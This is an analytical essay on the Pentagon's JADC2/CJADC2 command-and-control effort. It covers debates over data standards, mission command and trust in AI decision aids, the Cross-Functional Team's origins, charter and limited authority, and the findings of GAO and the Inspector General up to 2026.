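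The example of Ukraine supports only part of their argument. Soldiers there chose the combinations themselves, without waiting for a ministry to specify them. But phones and Starlink terminals connect easily because companies had already agreed on standards and built networks.

The Joint Staff's case starts with that kind of preparation. With common labels and interfaces, software can combine the services' data without a new translation each time. A hundred systems then need a hundred adapters to one standard, instead of up to 4,950 separate connections. CNAS's *For JADC2 to Have a Chance, DoD Needs to Get Serious* (2021) likewise argues that the department had to take data standards more seriously.

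Patt had rejected this in 2017, calling interoperability standards "inherently inhibiting and unscalable". Negotiating them takes years and requires compromise, and a good idea that arrives after the agreement is either left out or forces everyone to renegotiate. DARPA preferred to write software to connect systems when a commander needed it. Patt's objection is a strong argument against making every service buy the same radio, and the Joint Tactical Radio System had already shown the problems with trying. The objection is weaker against a short list of common data labels, since even automatic translation needs reliable information about what each system's messages mean. The two approaches could work together, with standards for new equipment and translation software for the old. They differ more over who should be in charge when the network breaks.

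### Mission command and the machine's advice

McGiffin, an Army captain teaching at West Point, argues that JADC2 weakens the case for mission command, which relies on subordinates' judgment. Commanders delegated because information reached them too slowly. If AI can show a distant headquarters almost immediately what is happening, some intermediate headquarters become "extraneous and cumbersome", and autonomous weapons could shift control back up the chain of command.

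McGiffin's evidence for better decisions at the top comes from US Northern Command's response to COVID-19, when no enemy was jamming the data. A CSIS commentary argues instead that the central picture would degrade in a war with China, so the Department of Defense should design JADC2 for a likely collapse to small tactical units. Official policy is closer to this view. The department's summary keeps mission command and tells commanders to train with communications "severely impacted or completely disabled", though it also calls for "universal and continuous" information sharing.

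Clark and colleagues support delegation but think mission command as now practised would fail. A junior officer who loses contact has no planning staff and may fall back on standard tactics that the enemy expects. They would give that officer the control software. Their third wargame provides some evidence for both sides. The traditional team narrowed the gap in the number of actions when it trusted subordinates to work out the details. After it began to take losses, it went back to planning tactics closely, and one turn took so long that it had no time to plan the next.

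Giving junior officers software also makes them depend on its advice. Grayson's answer was to have people handle open-ended questions, such as which targets to pursue, and AI handle those with clear limits, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach them. This division is sensible for fuel and airspace, but it is harder to maintain when the software recommends a weapon, because the recommendation depends on what the target is, and an enemy will try to obscure that with decoys. A commentary in Breaking Defense warned that even the best decision aids will sometimes be wrong, and more often when an opponent withholds or manipulates the data.

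CSBA's players accepted most of the software's plans quickly, and the study counts this as evidence that commanders can learn to trust it. But the study also reports that the players tended to accept plans "without significant question or analysis". They paid close attention to a single score that the software gave each plan, although the score was not a true measure of the force's capability. The rules did not allow them to write their own plans. The results show that people will use such a system, but not that they can tell when it is wrong.

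The study's remedy is to introduce the software as an adviser, let it build a track record, and have it explain each plan. Players asked to see the expected communications, the planned movements and how much each unit contributed. Those explanations would help an officer notice a plan that relies on a broken communications link, but would be less help in spotting a false report about the target. Software that does well in exercises may also do worse against an enemy who behaves differently.

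### The idea by 2026

After the Air Force's 2020 trials, Grayson predicted that commanders near the front could be building their own combinations of systems within five years. He expected the services to own many more small, quickly produced systems within perhaps ten years. Those first five years have passed, and the Pentagon has put Maven at the centre of CJADC2. Maven's users can choose among weapons, as in a kill web, but only if they have access to a shared platform. Clark and Patt wanted command arrangements to adapt to whichever communications links survived.

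The term is still in use. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, an undated research question from Air Force headquarters, says the joint force is moving toward a "mosaic" concept. It asks how allies with different rules for using force could share sensors and weapons that commanders keep rearranging, and what would determine the legal nationality of an autonomous system. Some Air Force planners evidently still take the idea seriously, but a coalition would need to answer both questions before it could fight this way.

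## How did these ideas reach the Cross-Functional Team's mandate?

On 31 January 2020 David Norquist, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to set up a Cross-Functional Team (CFT) for JADC2. Inside Defense (2020) reported that his memo gave the job to the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and to General John Hyten, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A cross-functional team brings together officials from offices that would otherwise work separately. Project Maven began as one in 2017.

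The goals predated the Cross-Functional Team. In July 2019 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), the senior military council that reviewed the joint force's capability needs, called for a secure environment in which the services could share data on threats in every domain. It also wanted JADC2 to connect headquarters to forces so that commanders could carry out decisions faster than an enemy. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) describes these goals without tracing them to any earlier concept. Cebrowski and Garstka had promised in 1998 that a shared network would speed up decisions, but that idea had circulated for two decades by 2019, so the resemblance doesn't show that the council drew on their work.

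### The charter, the strategy and the plan

| Date | Document | Approved by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Team's charter | Deputy Secretary David Norquist |
| February 2021 | Revised charter | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| May 2021 | JADC2 strategy | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin |
| March 2022 | Implementation plan | Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks |

Austin signed the strategy on 13 May 2021, as Vergun reported in *DOD Looking for Advanced Command, Control Solution* (2021). Hicks signed the separate implementation plan on 15 March 2022, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Release of Joint All-Domain Command and Control Implementation Plan* (2022). GAO's 2023 report has the May date for the strategy, but its 2025 report gives March 2022 for the strategy too. The strategy is classified, but the Pentagon released an eight-page public summary nearly a year after Austin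 signed it, according to Breaking Defense (2022). GAO probably took the later date from that summary.

The charter's text does not appear to be public. Norquist's memo carried the marking "for official use only", and outsiders know the charter mainly from GAO's paraphrase and from interviews with officers. In GAO's 2025 account, the team has three duties:

- to find the best joint solutions to gaps in command and control
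- to develop frameworks that guide the development of new capabilities
- to recommend how the department should allocate resources.

GAO may have been paraphrasing the revised charter, the version cited in its 2023 report. An Army article from March 2020, *Jointly planning to ensure sensor, shooter technology dominance*, gives some idea of the original. Bailey (2020) wrote that the team would identify technical solutions across the services, help them collaborate on experiments and recommend resources. At least two of the three duties GAO lists therefore date from the team's first weeks. Bailey does not mention frameworks, but by August 2020 the team had produced a reference architecture, a common technical design for the services to follow.

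### Members, working groups and lines of effort

The team's members are generals, admirals and senior civilians from the combatant commands, the services, the defense agencies, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office. They include officials responsible for buying weapons, testing them and estimating their cost. The deputy director of the J-6 chaired the team at first, and by 2025 shared the role with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Defense Department had created in 2022.

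Much of the work takes place in smaller groups. SIGNAL Magazine's *JADC2 Cross-Functional Team Adds Data Transport Group* (2021) put their membership at about 150 people, some of them from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. There were five groups at the time, and the team was about to add another. FedScoop's *JADC2 Cross-Functional Team adds new Transport Working Group* lists all six:

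- capability needs
- research, engineering and architecture
- data and standards
- demonstrations and assessment
- acquisition and transition
- transport and warfighter communications.

The transport group deals with the satellites, cables and radios that carry the data. It started work nearly two years after Norquist's order, which reflects the J-6's decision to begin with data standards. By January 2023, GAO had counted seven working groups and five planning teams.

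The strategy divides the work into five lines of effort:

1. Data: label information consistently and publish a catalogue of what exists.
2. People: train leaders, and prepare the pre-approved authorities that would let commanders act quickly.
3. Technology: develop AI, modernise networks and agree on a common design.
4. Nuclear forces: find where nuclear command and control can share policies and equipment with the conventional kind.
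5. Allies: modernise the exchange of information with partner countries.

The implementation plan assigns each task to an office and sets a deadline. For example, the Pentagon's research and engineering office had until the end of March 2022 to deliver standards for machines to exchange command and control data, and delivered a first version in February. Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, who led the J-6, said the plan also let people see what others were working on, according to Lopez in *JADC2 Implementation Plan Finalized, Signed by Defense Leadership*.

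### Advice without command

The team cannot order a service to buy, change or cancel anything. J-6 officers stressed this when they explained the revised charter in Breaking Defense's *EXCLUSIVE JADC2 Strategy To Hit Milley’s Desk In Days*. Brigadier General Rob Parker, the team's chair, called it a "direct extension of the JROC", but without the council's authorities. The team could examine requirements and purchasing plans and recommend changes to funding. It was also to work out gaps and overlaps among the services' projects before the council met.

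In AFCEA's *Signed JADC2 Strategy Provides 'Teeth' to Complicated Effort*, Crall described how the team's recommendations reach the deputy secretary. The JROC can turn them into formal requirements, which officials rank by risk and take to the Deputy's Management Action Group. There, the deputy secretary weighs them against the department's other needs and decides. Crall thought the lack of requirements had been a weakness, because without them "people do what is right in their own eyes".

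In April 2022 the JROC directed the military departments to conform to the reference architecture as they developed their JADC2 capabilities. This directive carried more weight than the team's advice, but it did not make existing systems compatible. The implementation plan, signed in March 2022, acknowledged that current projects did not follow common data standards.

Officials disagreed about whether these powers were enough. Members of four working groups told GAO that the services could ignore the team's recommendations, and some feared that the effort would lose momentum. The chair replied that the position had sufficient authority because the chair could take disputes to the deputy secretary's group. That power works only if senior leaders are willing to overrule a service, and they can't settle every disagreement about a radio or a data format. The chair agreed that the team had too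 few people, and a 2022 review recommended adding ten.

### The Joint Warfighting Concept

The best-documented link between the earlier ideas and the team's later work is the Joint Warfighting Concept, the Joint Staff's classified account of how the services would fight a major power together. Defense Secretary Mark Esper ordered it after a wargame in autumn 2019. He wanted a common plan for defeating China's military that could guide modernisation to 2030. According to Blythe, the services had already written their own concepts, including the Army's Multi-Domain Operations, and the Joint Staff had to fit them together.

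The Joint Staff tested the first draft in its annual wargame in October 2020, and the American side failed to achieve its objectives. Vice Admiral Stuart Munsch, who led the directorate responsible for the concept, abandoned much of the draft. His staff replaced it with an approach called Expanded Maneuver, in which the force would gain superiority in particular places and then exploit it. Blythe, who drew on interviews with Munsch, writes that this approach was based on existing work on multi-domain operations and network-centric warfare. Pentagon researchers also helped validate the kill webs that supported it.

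Four supporting papers covered command and control, joint fires, logistics under attack and information advantage. The Air Force and the J-6 jointly led the command and control paper. According to Breaking Defense, General David Goldfein, then the outgoing Air Force chief of staff, described his service's part of the concept as "Joint All-Domain Command and Control". The J-6 was helping to write the command and control paper while its deputy director chaired the team, so ideas could pass easily between the concept and the team. However, neither Blythe nor the J-6 officers who explained the revised charter attribute any of its wording to the concept or to the failed wargame.

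General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed the concept in March 2021, more than a year after Norquist ordered the team's creation, so the concept cannot be the reason the team exists. Esper's original order came before the team, but the JROC had set JADC2's goals even earlier.

The concept did influence the team's later work. Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner, then its director, told a defence symposium that the team was preparing a campaign plan around "key operational problems" from the Joint Warfighting Concept, Janes reported. The JROC also connected the team to the concept. The council had mostly approved what the services proposed, but Hyten and his successor, Admiral Christopher Grady, used it to seek the capabilities that the concept required. Because the team prepared the council's decisions on JADC2, it would have had to take the concept into account.

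### Incompatible systems and pressure from Congress

GAO attributes JADC2 to officials' worry about the services' incompatible systems, a more ordinary reason than any of these concepts. The F-22 and F-35, for example, could not share information with each other, in part because the Air Force had bought them with different communication systems. Norquist also signed the Department of Defense's *DoD C3 Strategy*, on command, control and communications, which called for a move away from "stove-piped solutions" on the way to JADC2. An official with that goal would have had reason to create a coordinating team even without knowing about mosaic warfare.

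Congressional pressure is easier to document after the team's creation than before it. For fiscal year 2021, lawmakers required the Air Force to set out technical requirements and costs for its Advanced Battle Management System. A House committee later asked the department for an inventory of JADC2 projects, with their costs, schedules and performance goals, by the end of 2022. According to Shephard's *Congressional criticism prompts creation of new office to oversee JADC2*, lawmakers' concern that the services' parallel projects might undercut interoperability also contributed to the creation of an office for JADC2 acquisition and integration, separate from the team. Congress therefore helps explain the growing demand for plans and cost figures, but there is little evidence that it prompted Norquist's order.

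### Matching the tasks to the earlier ideas

The table below labels a connection "stated" if a document or participant makes it, "inferred" if it rests on resemblance, timing or shared personnel, and "absent" if there is no good evidence for it. The kill webs in the table come from the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of trials run by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

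| Task | Nearest earlier idea | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link sensors to weapons | Sensor-to-shooter aim | Stated | Bailey reported an "all sensors and all shooters mandate" in March 2020 |
| Find joint solutions to capability gaps | Multi-Domain Operations | Inferred | Both depend on combining several services' capabilities |
| Develop frameworks and data standards | Third Offset | Inferred | Robert Work had called for common data standards by January 2017 |
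| Recommend resources | None | Absent | This is ordinary budget work |
| Speed up decisions with AI | Network-centric warfare and the Third Offset | Inferred | The aims are similar, but the public strategy summary names neither |
| Integrate nuclear command and control | None | Absent | None of the earlier concepts appears as a source |
| Share information with allies | None | Absent | Officials cite the practical needs of coalitions |
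| Choose problems for the campaign plan | Multi-Domain Operations and network-centric warfare | Stated, but indirect | BryerJoyner links the plan to the Joint Warfighting Concept, and Blythe links the concept to both ideas |
| Test joint kill webs | Mosaic warfare | Inferred | The term is the same, and the office running the trials co-chairs the team |

Bailey's article shows that people working on JADC2 in early 2020 saw linking sensors to weapons as part of the job, but not that they took this aim from AirLand Battle or any other concept. The campaign plan connection does name the concepts, but it concerns work done years after the team was created.

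Of the three ideas, mosaic warfare has the weakest claim to have shaped the team's mandate. The Congressional Research Service lists it in relation to JADC2 as a whole, not to the team's duties. "Kill web" had also become a common term, so its use alone doesn't show DARPA's influence. Blythe compares the kill webs behind the Joint Warfighting Concept to earlier Army planning and does not mention DARPA.

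### From every sensor to 12 functions

The most direct link to the sensor-to-shooter aim weakened as the team's work developed. A senior Air Force official told GAO, before its 2025 report, that people now largely considered the early slogan about every sensor and every shooter unrealistic and unhelpful. The team's briefings from 2020 to 2024 included the message that JADC2 was not "primarily sensor-to-shooter". The change was gradual, and Vergun's official news article of March 2022 still used the old formula.

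In October 2024 the team completed an initial capabilities document, which identifies gaps in what the joint force can do and proposes ways to fill them. It sets out 12 functions that JADC2 systems should be able to perform.

| Capability | Functions |
|---|---|
| Understand the situation | Process data from the intelligence agencies and the department; compare the people needed with those available; track targets across domains over time |
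| Plan | Combine the joint force's actions for decision-makers; generate and choose courses of action; align plans with those of other headquarters |
| Direct forces | Distribute control and manage authorities, such as rules of engagement; send mission-type orders to subordinates; monitor whether forces achieve their objectives |
| Work with allies | Share data; include allied capabilities in plans; inform and direct allied forces |

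The list still includes tracking a target and choosing how to attack it, but most of the functions concern planning, authority and cooperation. This is closer to what Clark and Patt wanted in 2021, when they asked for help with decisions instead of universal connection. GAO does not credit them or any other critic with the change. Officials in the military departments welcomed the document because it gave them some general guidance on what to build.

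### GAO's findings in 2025

The team's strategy, plans and technical documents gave general guidance, but GAO found that they did not establish a framework for guiding investments or tracking progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, was among those asking which capabilities to prioritize. Air Force officials and some at the combatant commands said the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control.

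In August 2022, before these findings, the team's records showed almost all of the implementation plan's critical tasks on schedule. But an office can deliver a catalogue or a set of standards on time without anyone knowing whether commanders make better decisions as a result.

GAO also found that successful methods were not spreading. US Central Command reported that techniques from one of the Global Information Dominance Experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. But the organisations running such trials had not shared their lessons widely, so others risked spending time on problems already solved.

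Some of the largest obstacles were outside the team's control. Secrecy markings kept allies from seeing data they needed, including a database that GAO's sources called critical to cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The military departments' authority to classify data does not let them move it between levels of secrecy. The intelligence agencies have their own data standards and often do not share their data with the wider department. Allies may also lack agreements with one another. If Australia and Japan had each agreed to share data with the United States but not with each other, they could not join the same network. The team's leaders told GAO that such problems were beyond their purview, and GAO concluded that senior leaders would have to address them.

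GAO recommended that the department establish a framework for investment and progress, share the lessons of its experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. The department partly agreed with the first recommendation and agreed with the other two. It argued that its capability portfolio management process, which reviews related investments together, would, once mature, give the defense secretary the necessary information. GAO accepted that this process could largely meet the recommendation if it included clear guidance and a way to measure progress.

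The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (July 2025) found similar problems in the line of effort on allies. It reported some progress, but found that the department still shared classified information with foreign partners over separate networks. The approach in the implementation plan also risked conflicting with existing policy on sharing information with them. The Inspector General described the team's primary responsibility as implementing the CJADC2 strategy.

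### The position in 2026

In July 2026 GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open, but the concept remained in use. In June, *Connecting the battlefield* (Mills and Rosario, 2026) had described CJADC2 as the framework around which Army engineers were planning their networks. The department's budget request for fiscal year 2027 was meant to move CJADC2 beyond what DefenseScoop called "fragmented" deployments.

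It is less clear whether the team still meets in the form the Inspector General described. Its route to a binding decision has changed in any case, because in an August 2025 memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to the requirements system that the JROC had overseen and told the council to stop approving the services' own requirements.
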